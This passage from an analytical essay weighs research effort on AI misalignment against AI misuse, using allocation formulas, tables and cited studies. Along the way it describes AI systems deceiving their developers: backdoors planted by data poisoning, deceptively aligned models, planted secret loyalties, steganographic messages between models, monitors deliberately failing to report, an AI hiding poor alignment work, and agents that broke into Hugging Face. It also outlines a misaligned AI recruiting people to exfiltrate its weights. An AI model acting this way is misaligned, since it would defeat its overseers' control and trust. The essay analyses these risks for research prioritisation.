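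Open-weight models are the strongest argument against spending much effort on safeguards for closed ones. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best closed models. If an attacker can wait that long and then download a model with the same abilities, guarding the closed one may seem pointless. Filtering helps only if every developer of a capable open-weight model does it, because an attacker needs only one unfiltered model. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once they release it, which is why the British MPs want stronger safeguards before release.

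The argument is right that safeguards on closed models give only temporary protection against the misuse of any particular ability. But six to twelve months is a large part of the roughly two years that Toner expects society to have to adapt, and that time could be used to improve DNA screening or vaccines. Closed models also keep improving, so if they stay six to twelve months ahead, attackers will always need a guarded model for some abilities, the ones society has had the least time to prepare for. Safeguards would become much less useful if open-weight models caught up completely, or if today's open-weight models were already good enough for the worst attacks.

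### Whether companies will pay for it anyway

Machine learning researchers have to do part of the work of preventing misuse, because police officers and treaty inspectors can't train a classifier on a model's internal calculations. People who think researchers should concentrate on misalignment can reply that AI companies already have good legal and commercial reasons to pay for this work.

In the summer of 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after someone found a way past its safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the model returned three weeks after its original launch with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Few companies would need persuading by a charity to fix a problem that had just kept their best product off the market. Commercial pressure can also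 improve a safeguard. Anthropic's second generation of classifiers became much cheaper to run, partly because the first had been too expensive to use widely.

A company's incentive to improve its misuse safeguards is strongest after a failure that officials notice. At other times, customers complain about refusals, and a rival with looser safeguards may win their business. The company would also suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may stop improving its safeguards too early, as it may with alignment work.

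Companies also differ a great deal. Twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* notes that companies don't always follow them fully and that outsiders find them hard to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers vary widely in how much they reveal about their safeguards. Legal pressure is also incomplete. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, asks governments to require developers and the services that run their models to secure their systems.

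Even when companies fund this work, it takes machine learning researchers, some of whom could have worked on misalignment. Commercial funding mainly changes how much one more researcher would add. If a researcher turns down a job improving a company's classifiers and works on misalignment instead, the classifiers would be only slightly worse as long as the company hires someone nearly as good.

This reasoning doesn't apply to safeguards that no company has much reason to pay for. A developer that gives its model away earns little from making it resistant to retraining by strangers, which is probably partly why *Deep Ignorance* came from a nonprofit laboratory, a government institute and a university. Independent tests of companies' safeguards have the same problem, because the company with the weakest safeguards has the least reason to pay for an honest result. Working on either is likely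 to be a better choice for a researcher interested in misuse than taking another post on a large company's classifier team.

### How many researchers it needs

In an online discussion, one researcher defended work on making models robust against attacks, but thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research that safety-minded people do. Robustness overlaps only partly with misuse safeguards, since it includes resistance to accidental errors but not the vetting of users. Still, the figure gives a rough idea of how much of the field might reasonably work on technical defences against misuse.

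Of the 604 technical staff in McAleese's count, 5% to 10% would be about 30 to 60 people. The researcher expected the field to grow to 10,000 later this decade, which would raise that to 500 to 1,000. Anthropic's first classifier paper alone has about 40 authors, so even though many of them mainly do other work, the field may already have reached the limit for closed models.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that preventing misuse of closed models was the best choice for most people who want to do good, partly because the safeguards seemed fairly easy to build. They argued that criminals would need a huge number of requests to do enormous damage through hacking or persuasion, so society would notice and restrict access in time. They thought biological terrorism would not give such warning, but that developers could remove the relevant biology from the training data.

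Later results only partly support this optimism. Filtering turned out to take little compute, and classifiers now take much less than they did, yet GAO got usable plans from every platform it tried. Closing some of that gap requires new research, but companies could close some of it by applying methods they already have to more subjects and accepting more customer complaints. This second kind of work depends more on managers and regulators than on the number of researchers.

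The case for the first few people in a neglected part of the work can also be strong under a ceiling of 5% to 10%. If only 20 researchers worldwide were trying to make open-weight models resist harmful retraining, the twenty-first could easily do more good than the thousandth alignment researcher, provided that such resistance is achievable. *Deep Ignorance* is encouraging evidence that it is, because a modest team with small models improved resistance to retraining more than tenfold.

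## Research that helps with both problems, and research that trades them off

Many projects help with both misalignment and misuse, and some reduce one while increasing the other. Any rule about how many researchers should work on misuse overlooks this, because it treats each project as belonging to one problem. The more common these projects are, the less useful a ranking of the two problems is to a researcher choosing what to work on.

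### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misalignment and misuse. Ngo, who had researched the subject at OpenAI, offered the idea as a provocation.

The argument begins with the change from tools to agents. When people use AI as a tool, a person's harmful act is fairly easy to tell from a machine's. But someone who misuses an agent gives it a goal and leaves it to work alone, and it may then behave just as a misaligned agent would. The two cases differ in where the goal came from, but Ngo suspects that this difference is not the main thing to focus on.

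Ngo next argues that engineers would do much the same work whether they were addressing misalignment or misuse. Monitoring models' behaviour takes similar systems to monitoring users' requests. A deceptively aligned model behaves well until an input gives it a chance to pursue a different goal, much as a backdoored model does until it meets a trigger that someone planted in training. In both cases, engineers have to find the rare input that radically changes the model's behaviour. Models might also pass hidden messages to one another (steganography). Ngo compares these messages to jailbreaks because both are inputs that get a model to do something bad.

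Ngo thinks that, for governments, it matters more who is involved. Restricting open-weight models looks sensible if terrorists are the main biological threat, but if the threat comes from states, which will have capable AI anyway, open models might be worth having because they help defenders. The threat from misalignment also depends on who is involved, since a misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere.

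Ngo would therefore study "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. Defenders usually wouldn't need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge.

The comparison shows that defenders can use many of the same tools against both problems, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) maintains that misuse and misalignment remain distinguishable even when they occur together. It describes misuse as a change in what a person can do, which depends on the person's own ability, the AI's ability, and access to other resources. Measuring that change requires comparing people who have AI with people who don't, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. A system acting on its own goals has no user whose abilities could be compared in this way. Police can also reduce misuse without changing the model, by arresting the user or cutting off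 materials.

### A loyalty planted by an insider

Suppose an engineer secretly trains a company's next model to serve the chief executive, perhaps in preparation for a coup. The engineer is misusing AI, but an auditor examining the finished model has to look for a hidden goal, just as they would when checking for misalignment.

*AI Integrity* supports Ngo here. It lists misaligned AI agents as possible attackers alongside states, insiders and terrorists, because a misaligned model that helps train its successor could pass on its own goals. Its four defences apply to all these attackers: securing the training computers, checking the data, examining the model and monitoring it in use. Checking the data is hard whoever the attacker is. In an experiment that *AI Integrity* cites, Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 malicious documents.

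The source of the goal matters more for prevention, according to *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*. An engineer who plants a secret loyalty has to tamper with something, such as the training data, so the company can require several people to approve changes and can keep logs for investigators. These measures don't prevent a bad goal that arises from training itself. The risk of losing a career or going to prison may also deter an engineer, but it can't deter a training process.

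In other respects the engineer is harder to defend against, because someone who knows how the company audits its models can keep adjusting the loyalty until the model passes. But the engineer also has to solve part of the alignment problem, since they must give the model one particular goal and be confident that it worked. If alignment is very hard, the plotters might hand power to a model that serves nobody. According to the post, this risk probably wouldn't stop everyone, since some people might accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of controlling a loyal superintelligence.

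Since only a few people could plausibly benefit from a planted loyalty, auditors can pose as each of them and see whether the model behaves differently, or examine the model's internals for signs that it gives one person special weight. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that such signs may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about that person. A loyalty might also arise by accident, so finding one wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it.

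In this case, then, Ngo's proposal suits the auditor better than the people who protect the training process or investigate the crime.

### A misaligned system that recruits people

Suppose a misaligned system pays people to rent servers, open bank accounts and copy its parameters out of the company. Some helpers are criminals, and others think they are working for an ordinary employer. They look much like the members of any other conspiracy to a bank or a detective. One of them might talk to the police, and the threat of prison might deter the rest.

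Shah and colleagues recommend using defences against both misuse and misalignment in mixed cases like this, and leave open whether such cases also need special defences. Arresting the helpers could delay the AI system, but the system could recruit more until someone shut it down or corrected its goals. If a human had started the plot, arresting that person would often end it. This difference will shrink as agents become more independent, because an agent launched by a terrorist might carry on after the terrorist's arrest.

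Security officials have relevant experience even when a misaligned AI has no human helpers. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can be "functionally indistinguishable" from a disloyal employee, but that programmes for detecting disloyal employees have not yet adapted. Adapting them would be misalignment work, and security officials are at least as well suited to it as machine learning researchers.

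Both cases suggest that misuse and misalignment are different causes of harm but poor categories for sorting research projects. People can still compare how dangerous the two causes are, which is the subject of the size claim. The allocation claim is harder to defend, because researchers who follow it would choose one problem when the best project may address both.

### How Google DeepMind divides the work

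Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment but still combine much of the work on them. They classify a risk by who has bad intent, the user or the AI system. Another difference is that misalignment is a property of the model, so developers could in principle detect it by examining the model alone, whereas to recognise misuse they also have to know about the user.

They say existing institutions are fairly effective at preventing deliberate severe harm, which is close to the allocation claim's second premise. But they expect AI to enable more people to cause such harm, and they expect institutions to take time to adapt. They therefore plan for DeepMind to test models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards where needed, and have a team try to break those safeguards.

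The plan for misalignment starts with "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't assess alone. For example, two copies of a model might each show a human judge flaws in the other's answer. Developers would train the model on these judgements and look for unusual situations in which it needs more training. Monitoring and restrictions on the model are a backup in case this fails.

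Several tasks appear in both plans in slightly different forms.

| Task | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing abilities | Find out whether the model could help an attacker do severe harm | Find out whether the model could do severe harm if it tried |
| Monitoring | Look for users seeking dangerous help | Look for harmful actions by the model |
| Restricting access | Limit which users get dangerous abilities | Limit which systems the model can reach |
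| Attack exercises | Have a team act as malicious users | Have a team make the model itself try to do harm |

A model too weak to do severe harm is safe with respect to both misuse and misalignment, but Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that we can already rely on this less. Monitoring for misalignment also poses a distinct problem because an AI monitor might itself be misaligned and deliberately fail to report what it detects.

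### Work that serves both

Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour reliable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs, so it can both make jailbreaks harder and stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it a good candidate for reducing both risks because it stabilises a model's behaviour without giving anyone a new way to choose its goals. However, if the original goals are bad, a perfectly robust model would keep those too.

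Interpretability could reveal that a model is only pretending to be aligned, that its explanation of an answer doesn't match its reasoning, or that someone has planted a loyalty in it. In 2025 Shah and colleagues thought the field was too young to have provided such uses against misalignment. Anthropic's classifiers use probes, a simpler form of interpretability that already helps against misuse.

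Protecting model weights hinders both thieves and misaligned models that might copy themselves elsewhere. Shah and colleagues suggest making staff work through secure interfaces, so that few people can access the weights on their own. A company could restrict AI systems that help with research to the same interfaces. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that protecting weights is difficult because leading models are valuable and attackers have breached even the CIA and the National Security Agency. Protecting weights also doesn't prevent misuse by the company's leaders, who already control them.

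Vaccines, protective equipment and secure software protect people whoever launches an attack. DeepMind's plan includes using AI to fix flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, which would have helped against both the rogue agents of July 2026 and human hackers. These defences are most useful against misaligned systems of limited ability. A system far more capable than people might find an attack that nobody had prepared for, so researchers would still need to ensure that its goals don't lead it to attack.

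### When alignment helps a malicious user

Some alignment research may make misuse worse. Simon Friederich's *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023) argues that very advanced AI that always tries to do what its operators want would give them so much power that someone would almost certainly exploit it catastrophically.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that the danger is serious but deny that it follows from the meaning of alignment. The danger depends on whose goals the system serves. If it served everyone whose interests morally count, nobody would be left outside that group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to be a reliable tool for a dictator. Another partly aligned system might help with one devastating attack and still be likely to attempt a takeover.

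They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system has goals that match its operators' current goals, while a dynamically aligned system adapts when those goals change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a would-be dictator, who may need to give new orders at every stage of a plan. A statically aligned system makes this harder, but it can become misaligned as its operators change their minds. The tradeoff therefore depends on which techniques people develop and who uses them.

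They think the tradeoff is probably real for current techniques. Training on human or AI feedback makes models more helpful and honest, which also makes them more useful to someone planning an attack. Training models to refuse harmful requests only partly offsets this, because it is easy to bypass. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that constitutional AI, in which a model gives the feedback instead of people, has a similar problem because it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

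Representation engineering can alter a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more or less honest or inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internals, so it mainly helps developers and anyone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one. It builds on the same methods that auditors use to read internal activity, so progress in interpretability may not be purely beneficial either.

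The tradeoff is sharpest for corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct its goals. This could prevent an AI takeover, but whoever controls a corrigible system can also give it terrible goals. A capable system that firmly resisted misuse would be safer in a dictator's hands, but harder to fix if its developers had made a mistake.

These assessments are tentative because they rest on a few techniques and on reasoning about AI far more capable than today's. They don't imply that researchers should abandon alignment, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also rejects a halt, partly because criminals and terrorists could use models much more easily without such safeguards.

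### Social measures that reduce both risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social measures are less likely than technical ones to reduce one risk while increasing the other. If companies and countries were racing less, they would have more time to align their systems and to protect them from misuse. Slowing especially dangerous kinds of development would also give regulators time to adapt. They also expect outside risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm, and checks on customers' identities to help with both problems.

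One important exception is more public money for alignment research, which could bring the same tradeoff between misalignment and misuse as the techniques it pays for. Another is releasing model weights, which lets more independent researchers study alignment and makes it harder for a few people to monopolise AI, but also makes the model available to terrorists and to people who may not keep it aligned.

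Social measures such as laws and monitoring also have more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. They can affect what people do with AI, but could do little about a system already powerful enough to overcome them. This gives some support to the allocation claim, because lawyers and officials can do more about misuse.

### Christiano on whether alignment is dual-use

In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether authoritarian governments could use published alignment methods to make AI enforce their ideology. Christiano, who had led the invention of training from human feedback, said the methods were "super universally applicable". He described alignment as one of the technologies that together make AI useful, so it contributes to all the other harms from AI, including authoritarian rule.

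Poorly aligned AI would leave a larger buffer between society and malicious uses, because people would find it less useful. Christiano considered this one of the least efficient ways to get a buffer. He preferred limiting computing power or the development of powerful AI, and he cared enough about the risk of takeover to think alignment research worthwhile.

Christiano also considered the objection that alignment research speeds up AI by making it more attractive to use. The objection has some force because faster progress leaves governments less time to prepare for misuse. If the only reason to want slower progress were to have more time for alignment, the objection could never show that alignment research was harmful overall. He estimated that alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of takeover before it brought AI forward by as much as a year. Someone who thinks AI would be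 bad on balance even without a takeover could reasonably conclude that alignment research does more harm than good.

### Counting both effects

A fair ranking would count each project's benefits for both problems and subtract any harm. The invented figures below show how much this can change the ranking.

| Project | Good done on misalignment | Good done on misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a model's behaviour more precisely | 10 | −5 | 5 |
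| Finding hidden goals inside models | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Protecting model weights | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Blocking dangerous requests | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If we count effects on misuse as well as misalignment, research on precise control falls from first place to last, and research on finding hidden goals rises from second to first.

How much to subtract depends on the size of each risk. If misalignment is three times as large a risk as misuse, a technique that removes 1% of the misalignment risk does more good than harm unless it adds more than 3% to the misuse risk. But the earlier estimate of perhaps three or four times compared misalignment with misuse by terrorists and criminals. Alignment techniques may do more for governments and company leaders, who have the access and skilled staff to make full use of them. If misuse by these groups is as large a risk as misalignment, the same technique does more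 harm than good if it adds more than 1% to the risk of such misuse.

If companies would soon develop a technique anyway, a researcher who works on it adds less to both its benefits and its dangers. To make the dangers easier to estimate, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want every technical alignment paper to include a short assessment of how its methods could help malicious people.

Projects that help with both problems may also be less neglected than they look. Robustness, for example, was already crowded in 2022. If 100 alignment researchers and 300 security engineers already protect model weights, the next recruit joins a field of 400. Someone who credits such work with both benefits should also count everyone who does it for either reason.

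## How far each argument holds without the other

The case for working on misalignment rests on two uncertain claims: that misalignment is the larger risk, and that far fewer people work on it than on misuse. Estimates of the risks come mostly from opinion surveys, and nobody has a reliable count of the people whose work helps against AI misuse. A researcher choosing now therefore needs to know how strong the case would still be if one of the claims were false.

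### Four combinations

If returns are logarithmic, one more person working on a problem does about S · k / R units of good, where S is the problem's scale, k its tractability and R the number of people already working on it. The invented examples below vary only the figures for misuse. Misalignment always has a scale of 10 and 1,000 people working on it, and both problems are equally tractable.

| Misalignment compared with misuse | Scale of misuse | People working on misuse | Better choice for one more person |
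|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and more neglected | 3 | 10,000 | Misalignment, 33 to 1 |
| Smaller but more neglected | 20 | 10,000 | Misalignment, 5 to 1 |
| Larger but equally neglected | 3 | 1,000 | Misalignment, 3.3 to 1 |
| Smaller and equally neglected | 20 | 1,000 | Misuse, 2 to 1 |

With these figures, either claim alone is enough to favour misalignment, but the result also depends on how far the other claim is from being true. If ten times as many people work on misuse as on misalignment, misalignment remains the better choice until misuse is more than ten times as large a problem. If misalignment is 3.3 times as large a problem as misuse, it remains the better choice until more than 3.3 times as many people work on it.

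Cancer and tuberculosis are a real case in which size favours one problem and neglectedness the other. According to Coefficient Giving, cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding. If the two diseases are equally tractable, the formula implies that an extra dollar is 12.5 times as useful for tuberculosis. Coefficient Giving still funds some work in crowded fields if they are important enough. This is consistent with the formula, because a problem can be large enough to make up for the number of people already working on it.

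The table treats misuse as a single problem, but one form of it, the use of AI to seize power, has far fewer specialists than misalignment. For that form, the answer depends mostly on how a researcher counts indirect effort, so the size claim is a weak guide even if it is true.

### The break-even condition

Let s be how many times as large misalignment is as misuse, t how many times as tractable it is, and n how many times as many people work on misuse. One more person does more good on misalignment if

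s · t · n > 1

The table assumes that misalignment and misuse are equally tractable (t = 1). If they aren't, misuse is the better choice when it is more than s · n times as tractable as misalignment. That threshold is 33 if both claims are true, 5 if misalignment is more neglected but not larger, and 3.3 if it is larger but not more neglected. If both claims are false, misalignment is the better choice only if it is more than twice as tractable as misuse.

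Differences of this size are possible. If doubling the effort would solve 10% of the misuse problem but only 0.1% of misalignment, misuse would be the better choice in every row of the table. If the figure for misalignment were 1%, misuse would still be better in every row except the top one. But in Cotton-Barratt's model, even a large mistake about the difficulty of alignment changes its tractability by only about a factor of two, which would not reverse any of the results that favour misalignment. The advice is therefore most likely to be wrong if nobody knows how to make progress on alignment at all, rather than if alignment is harder than people think.

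Even experienced funders have trouble judging tractability. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic cause selection* says the organisation now gives it somewhat less weight than in its early years, because a field that looks hopeless in its second year may look promising by its fifth. That is a good reason not to abandon alignment over a pessimistic guess. It is also a reason to distrust a lead of 3.3 to 1, since a funder that finds tractability hard to predict could easily be off by a larger factor.

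The neglectedness claim could also be true but irrelevant. *Against neglectedness* considers problems in which nearly all the value comes with a final breakthrough. If the breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally, and the value of adding another person depends little on how many already work on the problem. But nobody knows how much work alignment will take, so expected returns still diminish.

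### Advice to researchers

The table's comparison is for one additional person, and it changes as more people act on it. Suppose misalignment has a scale of 10 and 1,000 people working on it, while misuse has a scale of 20 and 10,000 people. The next recruit does five times as much good on misalignment as on misuse. Once 4,000 recruits have joined the work on misalignment, the next one does as much good on either problem. If the recruits come from misuse, the advantage disappears sooner, after about 2,700 have moved.

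The field would take about eight and a half years to grow from 1,000 to 5,000 people at the 21% annual rate that McAleese found for technical safety staff. Advice based on neglectedness could therefore be right for most of today's students but wrong for the people they later train. The claim about the problem's size doesn't become outdated this way, because hiring another alignment researcher barely changes how large the problem is.

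80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion for communities that coordinate. Their members should keep joining the best problem area until the returns there fall below those in the next one. Even if everyone agreed on the priorities, its rough ideal would have only 40% of people working in the top area and 23% in the next one or two. The rest would study which problems to prioritize, explore neglected areas that might become more important, or work where success is likely. 80,000 Hours warns that any share could be wrong by ten percentage points or more, though the general idea is sensible. People who are certain that misalignment is the most pressing problem can still want more than half their colleagues to work on something else.

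MacAskill argues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that the other problems raised by very advanced AI are together at least as important as technical alignment and biological risk. Some of these other problems are highly neglected. If he is right, researchers who consistently choose problems by neglectedness may end up working on neither alignment nor the best-known kinds of misuse.

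### Advice to governments

A government that divides a whole budget has a different problem, because it decides how many people work on each risk. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, it does the most good when the last dollar is equally useful on both. If A is the amount for misalignment and B the whole budget, this happens when

10 / A = 3 / (B − A)

for scales of 10 and 3. Out of $1 billion, the government should spend about $770 million on misalignment and $230 million on misuse. With scales of 10 and 20, it should spend a third on misalignment. Neglectedness doesn't enter the calculation, so the size claim alone could guide this decision. But it doesn't justify spending everything on the larger risk.

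This is a standard method for large funders. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* describes it as giving money first to the cause where a dollar does the most good, and continuing until an extra dollar does equal good in each cause. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, explains how Open Philanthropy tried to equalise returns in its global health and wellbeing programme. *Concave and convex altruism* makes the related point that a funder with two causes that have identical diminishing returns always does better by splitting the money evenly than by favouring one.

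Neglectedness matters again if the government controls only new money. Suppose 1,000 people already work on misalignment and 10,000 on misuse, and the problems have scales of 10 and 20. If the government can hire 2,000 more people, it should assign all of them to misalignment. If it can hire 10,000, it should assign 6,000 to misalignment and 4,000 to misuse, which brings the totals to 7,000 and 14,000.

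A government also can't leave misuse to others, because it employs most of the police, inspectors and cyber defenders whom the allocation claim relies on. Cutting their jobs because misuse is already well covered would remove that coverage. *Effective altruism and free riding* describes a similar problem among donors. People who fill only the gaps that others leave rely on those others to keep paying for the crowded problems, and if everyone did this, the shared problems could lose their support. In the discussion of the post, its author stopped short of calling this irrational or immoral. It is neither for an individual researcher, whose choice to work on alignment won't cause police forces to disband, but a legislature that reasoned the same way would do real damage.

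### Advice to AI companies

Neither claim is a reason for an AI company to drop its misuse safeguards. The allocation claim depends on someone else being able to do the work, but outsiders can't retrain a company's model or filter its live traffic. Even if the size claim is true, it implies only that a company, like a government, should put more effort into misalignment.

A small transfer of staff can be harmless even when a large one would do much more harm than good. Suppose developer-side safeguards have a scale of 1 and 100 people working on them, while misalignment has a scale of 10 and 1,000 people. At these staffing levels, one person is equally useful on either. But if companies moved 99 of the 100 to alignment, they would lose 1 × ln(100), or about 4.6 units of good, and gain 10 × ln(1,099/1,000), or about 0.9.

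An individual researcher has only one career, but a company can hire for both problems, move staff from product development or delay a release until its safeguards work. The company also created the model that an attacker would use. A company that cites the neglect of misalignment as a reason to weaken its safeguards is treating its safety budget as fixed, although it sets that budget itself.

### If catastrophic misuse becomes possible first

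Some people accept that misalignment is the larger risk but would still work on misuse first, because catastrophic misuse may become possible at a lower level of AI capability. A terrorist who wants to make a pathogen already has a goal, money and the physical ability to act, and needs AI only for the missing knowledge, whereas a misaligned system trying to take control has to outmanoeuvre everyone who might stop it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* also suggests that developers might create many of the most dangerous capabilities before AI is advanced enough to transform society.

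One forum writer concluded that estimates of misalignment risk already assume that humanity survives misuse. Let m be the chance that misuse causes a permanent catastrophe first, and a the chance that misalignment causes one if humanity gets that far. The chance of avoiding both is

(1 − m) · (1 − a)

If the misuse risk m is 10% and the misalignment risk a is 15%, the chance of surviving both is 76.5%. Cutting m by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.85 points, and cutting a by one point raises it by 0.90. Both figures would be the same if the risks came in the opposite order, so preventing misuse isn't more valuable just because humanity has to survive it first.

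The writer also thought that the overall risk from misalignment was well below 5% rather than 15%, partly because a catastrophe from misuse might come first. For that alone to reduce the risk from 15% to below 5%, misuse would need a more than two in three chance of causing a permanent catastrophe. A smaller disaster, even one that killed millions, would leave the later danger in place. Critics replied that misuse could cause extinction only with very powerful AI, by which time misaligned systems would be dangerous too. If so, misuse could cause mass death long before misalignment becomes dangerous, but the gap is much shorter for permanent catastrophe.

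Because the two chances multiply, progress on one problem makes progress on the other more valuable. *When causes multiply* recommends dividing resources between such causes according to how much a 1% increase in each would improve the overall result. A commenter answered that this interaction is usually too small to change priorities. With the figures above, cutting the misuse risk from 10% to 9%, an enormous achievement, would make alignment work only about 1% more valuable. The commenter is right that diminishing returns within each problem matter much more to one additional person choosing between them.

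The order in which the risks arrive does change the deadline for work on each. If dangerous misuse becomes possible in 2028 and a takeover in 2034, work on misuse can't wait, while some alignment work can. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should do work earlier and give priority to risks that might come early. But the argument also applies within misalignment. Cotton-Barratt worried that people were neglecting the possibility of AI arriving soon, which would leave no time to deal with it later.

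Alignment research may also need to start long before its results are needed. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord compared some research to a skyscraper, whose builders have to finish one storey before they start the next. Suppose alignment requires seven consecutive stages of a year each and has to be finished by 2034. Researchers who begin in 2027 finish on time. If they spend two years on misuse first, they finish two years late, and doubling their numbers may not help.

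Ord was less certain about this effect than about the others in the essay, and also gave a reason to wait. He argued that people see distant problems poorly, so early research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as later research. That was a strong point in 2014, when the median expert in one survey gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. It is weaker now that researchers can study misaligned behaviour in real systems, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

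In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates. His median for AI that could take over if misaligned is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he also wants some people to do foundational research, train students and start new fields, which produce results only after several years. The timing argument is therefore a good reason to move some people to urgent misuse work now, but not to postpone alignment research until that work is finished.

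### If alignment proves easy

The value of preventing misuse also depends on the later risk from misalignment. Cutting the misuse risk by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 0.95 points if the later risk is 5%, but by only 0.2 points if it is 80%. Preventing misuse therefore does almost five times as much for humanity's long-term survival if alignment proves easy, although it saves lives in the near term either way.

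If alignment is easy, another alignment researcher would also have less to do, and misuse could become more dangerous. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd describes a future in which developers build very capable AI that follows human orders. Unless someone stops others from building such systems, the systems spread, and whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd knows of good arguments that this isn't inevitable but still finds it frighteningly likely. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen similarly argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it gives, whether or not it escapes control.

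Neither argument shows that alignment will be easy. If it is hard but solvable, another alignment researcher could matter a great deal, and controlling misuse would not make up for failing to solve alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is about equally likely to be easy or hard should want people working on both problems.

### If circumstances change

Changes already partly under way could also shift the balance. The table shows how three of them, taken one at a time, would affect the earlier figures.

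| Change | If misalignment is larger and more neglected | If misalignment is smaller but more neglected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Misalignment, 33 to 1 | Misalignment, 5 to 1 |
| A third of the people working on misuse leave | Misalignment, 22 to 1 | Misalignment, 3.3 to 1 |
| AI does as much alignment research as 9,000 people | Misalignment, 3.3 to 1 | Misuse, 2 to 1 |
| Open-weight models triple the scale of misuse | Misalignment, 11 to 1 | Misalignment, 1.7 to 1 |

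All three together would make misuse the better choice even if misalignment is the larger risk, by about 1.35 to 1.

A loss of staff has the smallest effect because the formula depends on proportions. In the right-hand column, misuse would become the better choice only if four-fifths of the people working on it left. But head counts can understate the damage. CISA, the American cyber agency that lost almost a third of its workforce, also lost David Stern, whom Greig describes as the driving force behind an important ransomware programme. A new recruit can't immediately replace someone like that. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reports that the agency has set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities, so there may be better evidence of its condition by late 2027. If the review finds the agency weak, the natural remedy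 is to hire more cyber defenders. Machine learning researchers should change their plans only if that weakness leaves work that needs their skills.

Automation could change the result more, because it could end the neglect of alignment research within a few years. The comparison would stay the same if AI multiplied the work on both problems equally, but it would probably multiply alignment work more, since alignment researchers do most of their work on computers, while much of misuse prevention involves inspecting laboratories, making vaccines and persuading legislators. However, a misaligned AI system might do poor alignment research and hide this, so people who can check such work would be more valuable than the table indicates.

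Open-weight models are the hardest change to assess. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described retraining the company's own open-weight model on tasks related to biological threats and hacking, to try to make it as dangerous as possible. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological capability. That result is now more than a year old, and in October 2026 CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cited researchers who say China's adoption of open-weight models is closing the gap in AI capability with the United States.

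If an open-weight model could help someone start a pandemic, misuse would be a larger problem, but many machine learning researchers could do less about it, because attackers could avoid closed models and their safeguards. Most of the urgent work would fall to DNA suppliers, health agencies and vaccine makers, though technical researchers could still, for example, make later open-weight models harder to retrain for harmful purposes. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026) examines how mistakes by model distributors, developers and governments might contribute to an attack. A website that hosts models could refuse to carry a dangerous one, but it couldn't retrieve existing copies. Researchers who want to work on open-weight models can therefore do the most good before a dangerous one exists, while developers can still change what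 they release.
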